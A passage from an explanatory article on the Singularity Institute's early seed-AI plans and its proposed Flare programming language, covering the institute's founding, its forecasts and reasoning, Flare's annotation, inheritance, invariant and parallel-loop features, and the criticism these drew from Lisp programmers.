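# The Singularity Institute's early AI designs: the Flare programming language and Levels of Organization in General Intelligence

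## Why did the Singularity Institute plan to build an AI itself?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that set out in 2000 to build a machine more intelligent than any human. It still exists, and has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013, but by 2024 it was trying to convince the major powers to halt the development of frontier AI. In its first two years the institute put forward two designs. Flare was a programming language intended as a tool for the AI project. "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", or LOGI, was a long paper on what a mind consists of and how programmers might build one. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, and nobody built the mind that LOGI describes.

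Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Eliezer Yudkowsky incorporated the institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky, who was 20, supplied the theory, and individual donors provided all the money. The institute gave its main purpose on its tax form as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The "Singularity" in its name meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky thought the world would then change in ways no human could predict.

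Yudkowsky was blunt from the start about how the institute differed from a research centre. When someone on a mailing list asked whether it meant to study the coming Singularity or to exercise a belief system, he answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Brian Atkins, by then the institute's director, quoted the exchange in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* (2000) and added that a different group was already handling conferences and studies. Yudkowsky reasoned that the purpose of analysis is to choose a course of action. He believed that he had already done enough analysis to choose one, and that time was short.

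### Seed AI and Friendly AI

The institute planned to write a weaker AI that could take over the work of building a superhuman mind, rather than write that mind line by line itself. Yudkowsky called this weaker AI a seed AI. In *Re: seed AI* (1999), a message in which he claimed to have invented the term, he defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described a seed AI as starting out less intelligent than a human, redesigning itself to be more intelligent, and then using the added intelligence to redesign itself again.

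That loop is recursive self-improvement. Many ordinary programs tune themselves, but they soon run out of things to tune because the part that does the tuning doesn't change. A seed AI improves that part too, so each gain helps with the next. The mathematician I. J. Good had called the runaway case an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky called it a "hard takeoff", which *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines as the AI having started up a curve of self-improvement that needs no significant further human help and does not stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. He admitted that he could not say at what point in the AI's development this would start. He listed abilities that ought to be sufficient for it, but could not tell which of them were necessary.

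This uncertainty is why the AI's goals had to be right early. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals are reliably good for people. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined it by behaviour: an AI advanced enough to make real-world plans acts to benefit humans and does not harm them. The definition doesn't specify how the AI works internally, but it does rule out some easy solutions. A safeguard that depends on the AI being slow-witted or believing something false may work for a while but will fail once the AI improves. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force.

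Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, guessed that building a seed AI would be 80 per cent general intelligence, 10 per cent self-improvement and 10 per cent Friendliness. If making the AI safe takes only a tenth of the effort, a careful team loses almost no time to a careless one, and an institute worried about dangerous AI can reasonably try to build one first. But if it takes most of the effort, the institute is helping to start a race that it will probably lose.

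### The AI of the day

Both designs were a reaction against symbolic AI, which dominated the field from the 1950s into the 1980s. Its researchers assumed that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by explicit rules, so programmers could write knowledge down and have a machine reason with it. Much of this work used Lisp, a language that John McCarthy designed in 1958. Lisp works on lists such as (LIKES MARY CHESS), which holds three tokens, or names for things or relations. A Lisp program is itself a list, so one program can take another apart, change it and run the result. This makes Lisp attractive to anyone who wants programs to improve programs.

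A semantic network stores knowledge as named tokens joined by labelled links. One link, labelled IS-A, runs from CANARY to BIRD; another, labelled CAN, runs from BIRD to FLY. A program that follows both links concludes that canaries can fly, but it has no other information about canaries. If a programmer replaced CANARY with X17 and FLY with X42 throughout, the program would make the same inferences, because the English words have meaning only for the programmer. Much of LOGI attempts to explain what a concept would need to contain to avoid this problem.

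In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky blamed the field's poor record on its budgets. Researchers had planned small projects on computers weaker than a modern pocket calculator, so they had adopted theories that promised success with those resources, in which the mind was a few simple principles plus either a lot of hardware or a lot of facts. He considered Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko a large exception. It worked with rules of thumb that it could also revise, and it had produced novel results in fields from game-playing to circuit design. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI and thought that matching it would be enough for the first stages of his own plan.

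### From an industry to one small team

In 1998, before the institute existed, Yudkowsky published "Coding a Transhuman AI", on how to build a seed AI. In the early hours of 28 April 1999, he thought he saw a complete route to the Singularity, in which Flare, a language he had been sketching, could lead to a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) able to optimise itself, and that compiler could lead to the Singularity. He wrote this up as "The Plan to Singularity" and announced it on 1 January 2000 in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, with a target date of 2010 if work began soon.

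The Institute later planned to build an AI itself, but in this plan Yudkowsky wrote that a true mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic level of funding. His model was the Web, where small teams had made the core protocols and everyone else had supplied the content. The equivalent core would be Aicore, an open-source AI architecture that programmers would extend with modules for particular domains. For example, a module for cash-flow analysis would contain data structures to represent the accounts and small routines to detect simple facts about them. Aicore would supply the planning, prediction and design skills that work in any domain.

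The AI's first domain was to be software. Humans have a visual cortex but nothing comparable for source code, so Yudkowsky likened the human programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. An AI with a "codic cortex" could find bugs and cut development costs. Companies would pay for that, and the industry that formed around Aicore would give the AI practice at the skill a seed AI needs. New versions of Flare and Aicore would then alternate until the AI could read and write machine code, including its own, as easily as Flare. The nonprofit institute would start with one or two developers and later grow to a couple of dozen staff, with money from Silicon Valley millionaires if the cause became popular. Flare's design was unfinished, and Yudkowsky apologised for describing it at all.

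The plan lasted eight months. On 18 May 2000 Yudkowsky released a rewritten version of his design paper and announced in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* that the theory of general intelligence had arrived. The founders incorporated the institute in July, and on 1 September he marked large parts of "The Plan to Singularity" obsolete. He now thought an AI industry might be unnecessary, because the new theory might make a seed AI possible with far fewer resources. If it did not, the old plan could serve as a fallback. The institute intended to have a private research team, rather than an open-source project, take a seed AI through three stages of design.

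The decision to build the AI in-house rested on a theory and a new estimate of the hardware. Yudkowsky described both in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), where he said he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network" (a cluster of ordinary computers). He argued that because neurons fire only around 200 times a second, the brain needs enormous parallelism to do in one step what a fast chip does in many sequential steps. He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. If he started from the 10^17 operations per second he mentions in the same message, the new estimate is 10^13 or 10^14. He put a single chip of that year at about 10^9, so even the lower figure implies some ten thousand chips.

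Yudkowsky's correspondent, Samantha Atkins, wanted to see a development plan, a funding plan and preferably some peer review, none of which existed. He replied that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down, raised the money and hired the engineers. Tax-exempt status would come first, then a design detailed enough for engineers to start on, then funding and recruitment, and then the work itself. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but it means that the step from "no single project can do this" to "we can" depended on one person's confidence in ideas that nobody else had been able to check.

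The institute received tax-exempt status the following spring and opened to donations on 8 April with *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001). "Creating Friendly AI" followed, in draft on 18 April and as version 1.0 on 15 June 2001. It relied for its theory of AI on "General Intelligence and Seed AI" (2001), which had by then replaced "Coding a Transhuman AI" as the main statement of the design. On 23 July the institute announced that work on Flare had formally begun under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. The Flare web pages date from the same year.

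Two weeks later, in the milestones message, Yudkowsky set out the three stages. The AI would first reach general intelligence while modifying itself without understanding. It would then use that intelligence to redesign itself deliberately, ending by rewriting itself in machine code. Finally, its skills would be brought up to human level and beyond. He guessed that the AI could learn even tic-tac-toe only after programmers had got sequences of thoughts running, using concepts they had largely made by hand. The draft of LOGI appeared on the SL4 mailing list on 7 April 2002, and the paper was published in 2007. Yudkowsky has since declared everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier obsolete.

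### The race with nanotechnology

Yudkowsky considered the project urgent because he expected somebody to turn nanotechnology into a weapon capable of killing everyone. Nanotechnology, in the sense popularized by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, meant machines that build things atom by atom, possibly including copies of themselves. Yudkowsky described creating an AI as the way to win, and doing it before nanotechnology arrived as the way to avoid losing.

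*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later critical essay, quotes at length a 1999 passage in which Yudkowsky explained why he thought nanotechnology was close. He argued that laboratories could already produce any DNA sequence and turn it into a protein, and that atomic force probes could place single atoms. A hundred kilobytes of information from the future, specifying the right protein, would therefore be enough to give us nanotechnology overnight. Extrapolating the size of the smallest things people could manipulate gave a date around 2035, and Drexler was apparently saying 2013, but Yudkowsky guessed no later than 2010. His argument shows that the tools for carrying out a design existed, but not how long people would take to find the design that those hundred kilobytes would contain.

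In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that he thought it impossible for humanity to simply decline to develop dangerous technologies such as AI and nanotechnology. At best, most countries would agree to stop, and the rest would develop them a few years later. He also thought AI differed from the others because its makers could give it a conscience. A Friendly AI would help people deal with nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would help them deal with AI, so he concluded that AI should come first.

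He also had an argument for haste that did not depend on the danger of nanotechnology. As computers get faster, building an AI takes less insight, until someone might manage it by brute force or even by accident, but working out how to make an AI Friendly takes as much insight as before. Each year of delay therefore makes it possible for people who understand less to build an AI, so the best time to create a Friendly one is soon after the hardware first allows it.

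In 2001 the institute publicly forecast that its "final-stage AI" would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but cautioned that this was a guess and depended heavily on funding. Critics have since counted the forecast against Yudkowsky. The outer dates match two he had given in September 1999, in *Re: Singularity?*, where he thought other AI researchers would take until 2020 if he were not running things, and said he would like to have it done by 2005. About a year before the institute named 2010 as a probable date for the AI, "The Plan to Singularity" had given that year as the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, and had said explicitly that it was not the most likely date.

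## What was Flare, and how would a program written in it have worked?

Flare was a proposed general-purpose programming language, and its documents describe software that did not exist. The Singularity Institute (2001) sometimes used the present tense in its overview "because it's too awkward to keep using the future tense". Yudkowsky (2001) announced the first pages in *PROJ: Flare* on 16 July 2001, before the project had started, and warned that he had written them quickly. The project's home page lists him under specifications and architecture.

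Flare's central idea was annotative programming, in which a program can attach extra information to any part of its code or data without disturbing what is already there, even if the original programmer made no provision for it. The institute thought this was close to how people think, since we constantly note facts about things and act on them later. It hoped, while admitting that this was a big claim, that annotative programming would succeed object-oriented programming, which organises code around bundles of data and behaviour called objects.

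### Programs as trees

The institute chose to store data in Flare as XML, a text format for data arranged as a tree, because it leaves room for additions. Each piece of data, or element, sits between an opening and a closing tag, as in `<hands>2</hands>`, where the tag is `hands` and the content is 2. Elements can contain other elements, and a program finds an element by its tag. If somebody adds an `<age>` element next to `<hands>`, code that looks for `<hands>` still finds it.

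Lisp code often identifies data by position instead. In the list (LIKES MARY CHESS), the second place holds the person and the third holds the thing she likes. If a programmer inserts GREATLY after LIKES, code that reads the second place will treat GREATLY as the person. The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) describes this as the major difference between the two languages. Lisp programmers can also store data under names, in structures such as property lists, so the contrast holds for ordinary Lisp code but not for everything Lisp can represent.

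Flare programs would themselves be XML, stored in a form called FlareCode. Programmers would write in FlareSpeak, which looked much like Python, and an editor would translate between the two. According to the Flare project's *Idioms of Flare*, FlareSpeak would never exist on disk, because the editor would generate it from the FlareCode each time. One programmer could therefore read a file with English keywords while another read the same file with French ones.

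The specification notes of the Flare project show one statement in both forms. The programmer would see `theVar += 3`, which adds three to a variable. Without its comment, the file would contain:

```
<statement>
 <addeq>
  <left>theVar</left>
  <right><num>3</num></right>
 </addeq>
</statement>
```

Because the file explicitly records that this is an addition, another program could search for every statement that adds three to something without parsing the text first. A programmer could also put backquotes around an expression to get the expression itself rather than its value, and then build new code from it. Lisp programmers had been doing both for decades.

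Some Lisp programmers were scathing about Flare. In *Representing code as XML*, Conley (2001) asked an online Lisp forum whether the language would make AI easier to write. Kaz Kylheku replied that its designers had confused a way of printing data with a way of structuring it, because XML is text and a Lisp list is a structure in memory. Samantha Atkins had made a similar complaint to Yudkowsky a month earlier, telling him that a markup language was a crippling basis for an AI. He answered that by "XML" he meant a tree whose nodes have metadata and accept annotations, and that the angle brackets mattered only for saving a program or showing its internals to people. This answers Kylheku's point well, though it leaves XML itself as little more than a convenient file format.

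Kylheku's other objection was harder to meet. A program that edits another program's tree can produce a tree with no equivalent in the text language. He gave the example of C's `for` loop, which has three clauses between its brackets, and asked what an editor should display if a program added a fourth. The Flare project's specification simply required that the problem not arise. An editor had to be able to display any legal FlareCode file, and copying the display into a new file had to reproduce the original, apart from details such as time stamps. Early editors were allowed to fall back on raw XML for anything they couldn't translate, as Kylheku had predicted, but a programmer reading raw XML gets none of the benefit of FlareSpeak.

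Another critic in the thread objected that programmers could no longer use their favourite text editor. Programmers would indeed have depended on a Flare editor. If they typed extra spaces to line up a column of assignments, they could not save the spaces, because FlareCode had no place for them and the project absolutely prohibited adding one. Instead, each editor would line up code according to its user's preferences.

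In *JavaML*, Badros also represented source code, in his case Java, as XML so that tools could use a program's structure. But he offered the XML version as an alternative to plain text, which he thought was convenient for programmers. In *Extensible Programming* (2011), a programmer who had argued for storing programs as XML conceded that this was wrong and partly blamed the "storage format equals model" trap. The revised proposal asked only for a format that people developing new tools could inspect.

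### Bob's social status

The institute's overview illustrates annotation with two modules, which are separately written files of code. The "people" module defines a class, or template, for humans, and a program uses it to create an object named Bob. The "society" module then records that Bob has a social status of 19. The surviving copy of the overview has lost its XML listings. PLDB's *Flare*, an entry in an online database of programming languages, preserves what appears to be the listing for Bob himself. The listing below combines it with the annotation, which is a reconstruction from the tags that the overview describes:

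```
<human>
  <name>Bob</name>
  <hands>2</hands>
  <legs>2</legs>
  <age>35.23</age>
  <p-society>
    <status>19</status>
  </p-society>
</human>
```

Inside the society module, the FlareSpeak for this annotation is `person%.status = 19`, where `person` is a variable that refers to Bob. In any other module, the programmer would write `person%society.status`. Elsewhere, the Flare project put the dot before the percent sign, as in `bob.%status`, and no interpreter (the program that runs the code) existed to reject either version.

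The `<p-society>` element is a plane, Flare's term for a compartment that holds one module's annotations. If a medical module also gave Bob a status, "discharged", it would store it in a `<p-medical>` plane, and neither module would overwrite the other's data. Code in the people module that listed Bob's properties would get his name, hands, legs and age, but would find the planes only if it specifically looked for them. Annotations are elements too, so a third module could annotate the 19, perhaps with the date somebody assigned it. The protection against overwriting depends on the planes having different names, so two programmers who independently chose "society" could still overwrite each other's data.

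The institute called the benefit "innocence". Modular code can use other code without depending on its internals, while innocent code can work with other code even when neither programmer knows that the other's work exists. Ideally, twenty strangers could each write a module, and somebody could drop all twenty into a folder and have a working application. The institute expected this to happen "rarely if ever". The strangers would still need to agree on what their annotations meant, which a programming language cannot ensure.

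Python already allows a programmer to write `bob.status = 19` for an object that has never had a status, but the Singularity Institute did not consider this equivalent to what Flare would offer. In Python, `status` is just a text label, with nowhere to record what sort of thing a status is. The 19 is a plain number and cannot have an annotation of its own. If the value were a reference to another object, such as Bob's employer, a programmer could annotate the employer, which other code may also be using, but not Bob's link to it. Because Python has no planes, code that lists Bob's attributes would treat the annotation as part of him. And if the people module already used `status` for something else, the new value would replace the old one.

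A determined programmer could build most of this in Python with dictionaries and naming conventions. The institute compared that to writing object-oriented programs in C by manually building the tables that a C++ compiler generates. Only that programmer's code would follow the conventions, whereas Flare's interpreter and libraries would all support annotations in the same way. This is a reasonable argument for building annotation into a language, but much of the advantage appears only once other people write libraries for it.

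XML trees also posed a problem for AI because their elements can nest but cannot overlap. In the word "Flare", for example, there is no good way to put one annotation on "Flar" and another on "are". A program that analyses images needs to mark arbitrary sets of pixels, which may overlap or lie far apart. In its notes on the language's elements, the Flare project therefore proposed a special "data" type, in which every pixel keeps its own list of annotations. The project admitted there that the type was inelegant and poorly suited to Flare's XML-oriented representation, and that ordinary interpreters would almost certainly not have to support it. Yet the institute wanted it for its AI's sensory modalities, the systems that would turn raw input into layers of features.

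### Metadata, classes and parents

An element's tag stands for its metadata, the information about what kind of thing it is. When the interpreter reads `<hands>2</hands>`, it treats the 2 as a number rather than a character because the metadata for humans declares hands to be numeric. C++ and Java programmers must write such declarations in advance, but a Flare program could add to them while running. For example, `human1.arms^.location = "upper"` would apply the label "upper" to everyone's arms, because the `^` selects the metadata for human arms in general instead of one person's arms. The project's sample code then gives an extra arm to a human whose arms have the label.

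The interpreter would consult metadata constantly, so if one thread (a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others) can change the metadata, every other thread has to make sure it isn't reading a half-finished change. The specification notes left such changes to an advanced version of the language. Names used in the metadata could also clash with the names of a class's own properties. If the metadata for each class recorded how many objects of that class exist under the name `profile_usage`, no class could use that name for a property of its own. The project's tentative solution was to store the declaration for `arms` under `m-arms`, and it asked readers to write in with anything more elegant.

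In most object-oriented languages, a class determines which properties an object has and also supplies shared behaviour through inheritance. Flare separates these roles. The class determines which properties an object can have, and the object's parents, which are also objects, supply any values it hasn't set itself. Suppose a program creates two humans, `mother` and `daughter`, and gives the mother the surname Ridley. A request for the daughter's surname fails because she doesn't have one. After `addparent(daughter, mother)`, the same request returns Ridley. The program can then change the daughter's surname to Miller without changing her mother's. If it later clears the daughter's surname, the request returns Ridley again.

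The project took parenting from MOO, a language for describing text-based virtual worlds. According to a MOO guide from TECFA, an educational technology unit at the University of Geneva, a property on a new object starts out "clear", which means that it returns the parent's value, or the grandparent's, and so on up to the object that first defined it. The Flare pages' author knew of no other language with parenting, but the research language Self had used it since the 1980s and JavaScript worked in a similar way.

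Searching through a long line of ancestors takes time, so each class would keep a record of where its inherited properties are stored. Suppose the class Primate gives `arms` a default value of 2, and Human inherits it. If a programmer changes the default to 3, Human doesn't need updating, because its record holds the value's location, not the value. Changing the ancestry is much harder, because the interpreter would have to correct every record that depends on it, probably with all other threads halted. The project called this "a very dangerous operation" and thought that limited interpreters might forbid it.

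Multiple parents cause a different problem. Suppose D has parents B and C, both of which have parent A, and C contains an improved version of one of A's procedures. A search that goes from B up to A finds the old version before it reaches C. Flare's designers borrowed a solution from a Python design document, which is to list the full search order (D, B, A, C, A) and keep only the last occurrence of each entry, giving D, B, C, A.

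### Two-way references

A program often stores a reference to an object rather than a copy of it. Bob's `<employer>` element, for instance, would contain a reference to a company. In most languages, the company has no link back to Bob. If a C++ program deletes the company, Bob's reference still points to the same memory, which may now contain something else. Python and Java avoid this through garbage collection, which keeps an object in memory as long as the program can still reach it, but one forgotten reference can then keep an unneeded object there.

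Flare's interpreter would keep a list of all the references to each object. Deleting the company while Bob had a "hard" reference to it would cause an error. If the reference was "soft", it would become empty. The project named no earlier language with this feature. Similarly, the designer of a relational database can have it either refuse to delete a record that other records refer to or blank out their references to it.

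The lists would use memory, which the institute accepted as a general policy. It did not mind if everything took three times as much work, because faster hardware would make up for that, but it did mind overhead that grew disproportionately as programs got bigger. Two-way references threatened to create that kind of overhead. Every number in a program refers to the metadata for numbers, so threads would constantly be waiting for one another to finish updating the metadata's list of references. The specification notes suggested that the interpreter might not track references to such objects. That exemption contradicts the promise in *Idioms of Flare* that a program can always get a complete list of the references to any object.

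### Interception and Causality

An interception is an annotation that changes how an element behaves. A programmer could attach one to Bob's `arms` so that a procedure runs whenever code stores a new number there. The procedure could just record the event, alter the number, or take over the operation. The code that stores the number would not need to change. Python's special methods `__getattr__` and `__setattr__` were similar, but the Flare project pointed out that they work on an object's properties in general, whereas an interception belongs to a single property.

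The danger is that an ordinary-looking assignment could do almost anything. The project said that it must control the idiom tightly or "the code will melt down and the Flare project programmers will go insane". As a precaution, an element could refuse to recognise planes, so that data from an untrusted website couldn't add an interception. An interpreter that checked for interceptions at every step would also be hopelessly slow, so the specification notes proposed that an element should switch to a slower set of internal routines only when somebody intercepted it. A program without interceptions would then lose no speed, but the interpreter would become more complicated, since adding one element could change how the interpreter handles another.

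Interceptions could be used to build Causality, which the project considered one of Flare's most important features. Causality would keep one piece of data in step with another, much as a spreadsheet does. Suppose A is the list 1, 4, 6 and B is defined as A plus one, so B is 2, 5, 7. If the program moved A's last number to the middle, making A 1, 6, 4, the interpreter could mark B as out of date and recalculate it when needed, or it could make the same move in B, making it 2, 7, 5. The project admitted that the second method was slower for lists this small, but expected it to be faster when each item took a long time to recalculate. Two lists that each depended on the other would cause an error. In a program with many threads, the interpreter might also have to lock everything that depended on A before it could change A.

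### Invariants

The project's main protection against misuse of these features was the invariant, a condition that must stay true. The project took the idea from Eiffel, a language best known for such conditions. A precondition must hold when a procedure starts, and a postcondition must hold when it finishes. According to Eiffel Software's tutorial, a broken precondition means a bug in the code that called the procedure, and a broken postcondition means a bug in the procedure itself.

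Flare would add invariants that belong to a reference. A programmer could require that whatever car a reference points to has some petrol in it. If the reference switched to another car, the condition would apply to the new car, and if the reference became empty, the condition would lapse. This relies on two-way references. When unrelated code used up a car's petrol, the interpreter could find the references to that car and the conditions attached to them. Flare treated types as invariants too. A programmer could declare that a variable holds a number, as in C++, or leave its type open, as in Python, and the interpreter would usually treat the declaration as another condition to check. Other invariants, which the project compared to C++'s `const` and to functional languages such as Haskell, would stop a procedure from changing data it was only supposed to read.

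An invariant could also cover a whole program, for example by banning interceptions. For critical software, the project suggested that the interpreter introduce random errors during debugging so that programmers could check that an invariant caught each one. The project wanted to give programmers dangerous features and then help them build "armor-plated feet", meaning protection against their own mistakes.

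However, the authors warned that invariants "suck a great deal of computing power" and expected programmers to switch many of them on only while debugging. A program therefore must not rely on detecting a broken invariant as part of its normal logic, because the checks may be off in the finished version. Eiffel also lets programmers switch checks off, and *I2E*, an introduction to the language, describes several levels of checking, such as preconditions only. Eiffel Software justifies this by arguing that the conditions always hold in a program without bugs, so switching off the checks makes no difference. That is true, but programs with bugs that testing has missed lose protection, and in Flare those bugs could involve interceptions.

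### Situations and parallel loops

When one procedure calls a second and the second calls a third, any information the third needs from the first usually has to be passed through the second, even if the second doesn't use it. Flare's "Situation" pattern lets the first procedure share information with the third directly. For example, a procedure that recalculates a total might need a list of every figure the total depends on. It creates the list as a Situation variable, and any procedure further down the chain that fetches a figure can add to it. The list disappears when the procedure that created it finishes.

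Other languages call this dynamic scoping. Perl had it as `local()`, and early versions of Lisp used it for all variables. The Flare project said it declined because it had been the only way to declare a local variable in older Perl, and most programmers preferred the private kind that Perl 5 introduced. A more basic drawback is that someone reading the procedure at the bottom of the chain cannot tell which variable it will affect, because that depends on what called it. Flare would also let the lower procedure pass control up to one near the top and then get it back, a generalisation of how languages such as Java report errors. Common Lisp's error-handling system could already do this.

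Flare's loops would also have been unusual, because the interpreter could process all the items at once. In most languages, `for item in list` processes the items one at a time, in order. In Flare this would be a parallel loop, and a programmer who needed the items in order would write `for$`. Similarly, `foo[@] += 3` would add three to every number in the list `foo`, and the interpreter could use a separate thread for each number if that offered any advantage. Most computers in 2001 had a single processor, so it usually would not have, except in loops that had to wait for a disk or a network. In those, the interpreter could start on the fifth item while the fourth was still waiting.

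Occam, a language of the 1980s, already had a parallel loop, though the project knew of no language in which a procedure could call several others simultaneously. Flare would have made parallel execution the default, which carried a risk. In a loop that adds payments to a running total, for example, two threads might both read a total of 100 and add payments of 10 and 20. One writes back 110 and the other 120, and whichever writes last erases the other's payment. At least in the first versions, the interpreter would detect this clash and stop with an error rather than prevent it automatically. The programmer would then have to fix the code, perhaps with synchronized methods like Java's, which let only one thread at a time work on an object. Running totals are very common in programs, so programmers would have seen this error often. James Rogers, a member of the project's mailing list, thought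 that the interpreter might be able to handle such clashes by itself with acceptable overhead, and the project noted that in that case it might not need to compromise.

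## Why did an AI project want its own language, and what became of it?

The Singularity Institute wanted Flare as a tool for its programmers and did not expect the language to make a program intelligent. The Singularity Institute (2001) wrote that AI had traditionally driven advances in programming languages, but "usually for the wrong reasons". It did not believe that an AI's thoughts would have anything to do with the underlying language's idioms, but it considered the existing tools inadequate. It thought that writing an AI would be really hard without an object-oriented language, and probably wouldn't be easy without an annotative one either.

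The institute made bolder claims about the language itself. *Goals of Flare* opens under the heading "Earth needs Flare" and tells readers that "Flare is really good". The institute expected to solve problems in Flare that nobody could realistically solve in any other language. It expected even people who learned to read Flare without writing any to think differently about programming. Nobody had tested these claims, because Flare had no interpreter.

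### What Flare was supposed to make easier

The institute hoped Flare would save programmers' time. Most simple programs already ran so fast that users noticed no delay, so the institute wanted to use the spare computing power to make programs easier to write. *Goals of Flare* gives a first-hand example, a C++ mechanism for saving objects to disk, and estimates that using XML would have cut its development time by two thirds with no noticeable loss of speed. This is a good argument for giving up some speed, but Python programmers had already done that, and they could save their data as XML without a new language.

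The institute also wanted to use parallel hardware. A processor with twice the clock speed costs considerably more than twice as much, so two slower ones are a better buy if the work can be divided. Work that divides into a hundred tasks of twenty million operations each is much more common than a task that needs two billion operations in strict order. Programs written with Flare's parallel loops might later spread over many processors. The institute was also considering automatic distribution over a Beowulf cluster, the kind of hardware on which Yudkowsky planned to run the AI. Ordinary computers had several processors within a few years. But someone would still have needed to work out which parts of a mind can run separately, and the institute acknowledged that language support was "necessary but not sufficient".

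Finally, the institute hoped that programmers with no interest in AI would adopt Flare. They could have helped improve the interpreter and written libraries that supported annotations. In a mailing-list argument between Yudkowsky and Samantha Atkins, a third participant, who signed as Reason, thought XML was the best way to attract these programmers because so many developers were already building software on it. Reason also liked Forth, a language that lets programmers recompile parts of a program while it runs, but added that "no-one uses it". But XML's popularity might not have helped Flare, because its programmers would have worked in FlareSpeak, which was new to everybody, and would rarely have seen the XML.

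### From annotating code to understanding it

Flare was supposed to be especially useful for AI because it made it easy for programs to work on other programs. A program could search another program or try out changes to it, and the institute considered trying out changes strictly a task for AI.

Suppose a young AI is trying to speed up a procedure that returns a sorted copy of a list. The programmers have declared an invariant that the procedure has no side effects, meaning it changes nothing else in the program, and have attached tests in an annotation called `%test.benchmark`. The AI reads other annotations to find out what each piece of FlareCode does, alters a piece and runs the new version. If the new version breaks the invariant, the interpreter reports an error and the AI discards that version. Otherwise, the AI runs the tests and keeps the new version if it gives the right answers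 in less time. An AI working on machine code would first have to decode it, which the institute thought already took some intelligence. The institute therefore expected the choice of language to matter most early in an AI's development.

A program could go through all these steps without understanding anything, by making random changes and keeping the ones that pass. Flare would have made each attempt safer and easier to check, but it would not have helped the AI choose which changes to try, and even a short procedure can be changed in an enormous number of ways. To choose well, the AI has to know what the procedure is for and why each step is there. A programmer can attach the note "estimates the distance to an object", but if the AI has no concept of distance, the note is as meaningless to it as the name CANARY in a semantic network.

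In April 2001, three months before the project began, Samantha Atkins objected that an AI could not reason accurately about annotated software without a rich and precise way to describe what each component does and what its programmer intended. Nobody knew whether that problem was tractable, and Atkins did not see Flare as a large step towards solving it. Flare would have provided a standard place to put the descriptions, but the hard part was writing descriptions that a machine could use.

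Matthew Gingell, another list member, supported Samantha Atkins and warned that merely specifying a serious programming language is an enormous task. Yudkowsky answered that it would take a small fragment of the cognitive science needed to specify a serious AI, namely knowledge of how people handle annotations in their own thinking, just as object-oriented programming draws on how people think about objects. He may have been right that this was enough to design a pleasant language for people, but it does not follow that an AI would understand programs written in it.

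The institute conceded much of the objection in *Goals of Flare*. It thought that 90 per cent of self-improving AI, or perhaps 97 per cent, was cognitive science and had very little to do with programming languages. It also wrote that most of the real information about what code means would remain implicit, and would become truly explicit only to AIs. Only a capable AI, therefore, could supply the annotations that would help an AI most.

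### Was Flare necessary?

Adrian Tymes, a programmer on the same list, had gathered from "The Plan to Singularity" that the AI could not get past its first stages without Flare. He complained that the plan assumed Flare had solved certain problems, and that without a specification nobody could see how it would solve them. Brian Atkins, the institute's director, replied that the institute did not plan to rely on Flare, which was "nice if you got it, but not absolutely necessary". It intended to start coding its AI in Python late in 2001 and switch to Flare if it became usable.

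Less than four months later, Yudkowsky called Flare "necessary", though in the same message he said that the milestones for the AI had nothing to do with it. He expected small Flare routines to do many jobs in the early AI until its own thoughts could take them over. Eventually, the AI would rewrite itself in machine code and stop using Flare. The overview of the project was closer to Brian Atkins's view. If Flare wasn't ready in time, which seemed likely, the programmers would reluctantly write imitation Flare in Python for the prototype.

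If the team could start in Python, Flare was worth building only if it saved more work than it required. A new language needs an interpreter, an editor and libraries. The institute had one full-time researcher, so the plan made sense only if other people did most of the work.

### Finding people to build it

The Flare project's specification notes mention milestones called Flare Zero, Flare One and Flare Two that date from 1999, so the idea was at least two years old by April 2001. But programmers still had nothing to work from. In a message that month, Samantha Atkins quoted Tymes, who had offered to run the project full-time but never received the necessary information, and might no longer be available. Yudkowsky said that he could not start implementing Flare without a full-time person to run it, and that he was too busy with "Creating Friendly AI" to write anything up. Tymes advised posting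 the existing notes and letting somebody else work from them. When the questions continued, Yudkowsky said that requests for documents were one reason he hadn't got to Flare, and asked his critics to "stop bugging me about this".

Yudkowsky finally posted the preliminary pages on 16 July 2001. The project still had no funding, but a programmer in Atlanta, where Yudkowsky lived, was interested in leading it as a part-time volunteer. Yudkowsky invited anyone else who wanted to be "the Larry Wall of Flare" (Wall created Perl) to get in touch. He was considering C++, Perl and Java for writing the first interpreter, favouring C++, and warned that the formal start might be some time away.

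About a week later, on 20 July, the project was registered on SourceForge, a site for open-source software (*Flare Programming Language*, 2001). On 24 July, Yudkowsky passed on Dmitriy Myshkin's acceptance of the role of project leader (*Fwd*, Yudkowsky, 2001). Myshkin was "elated and honored", recognised how hard it is to get people to accept a new language, and hoped that Flare would speed up the institute's AI project. The futurist website KurzweilAI reported the launch in *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001), which quotes Yudkowsky as saying that Flare would let the AI "introspect and tinker with its own source code".

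Myshkin answered only to the institute's board. Flare's home page eventually listed five people: Myshkin as project manager, Yudkowsky for specifications and architecture, Mike Li as senior architect, and Michael Baj and Richard Walker as software engineers. The project also had its own mailing list. The institute hoped to write the first line of code in late August, about a month after the launch, although it was still working on the language specification.

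### The argument over Lisp

Much of the criticism came from people who thought Lisp could already do the job. In July, Samantha Atkins pointed out that most earlier work on self-modifying code had used Lisp. Atkins also objected that XML forces everything into a hierarchy, while real data often forms networks. Another of Atkins's objections was that translating between FlareSpeak and FlareCode would waste computing time.

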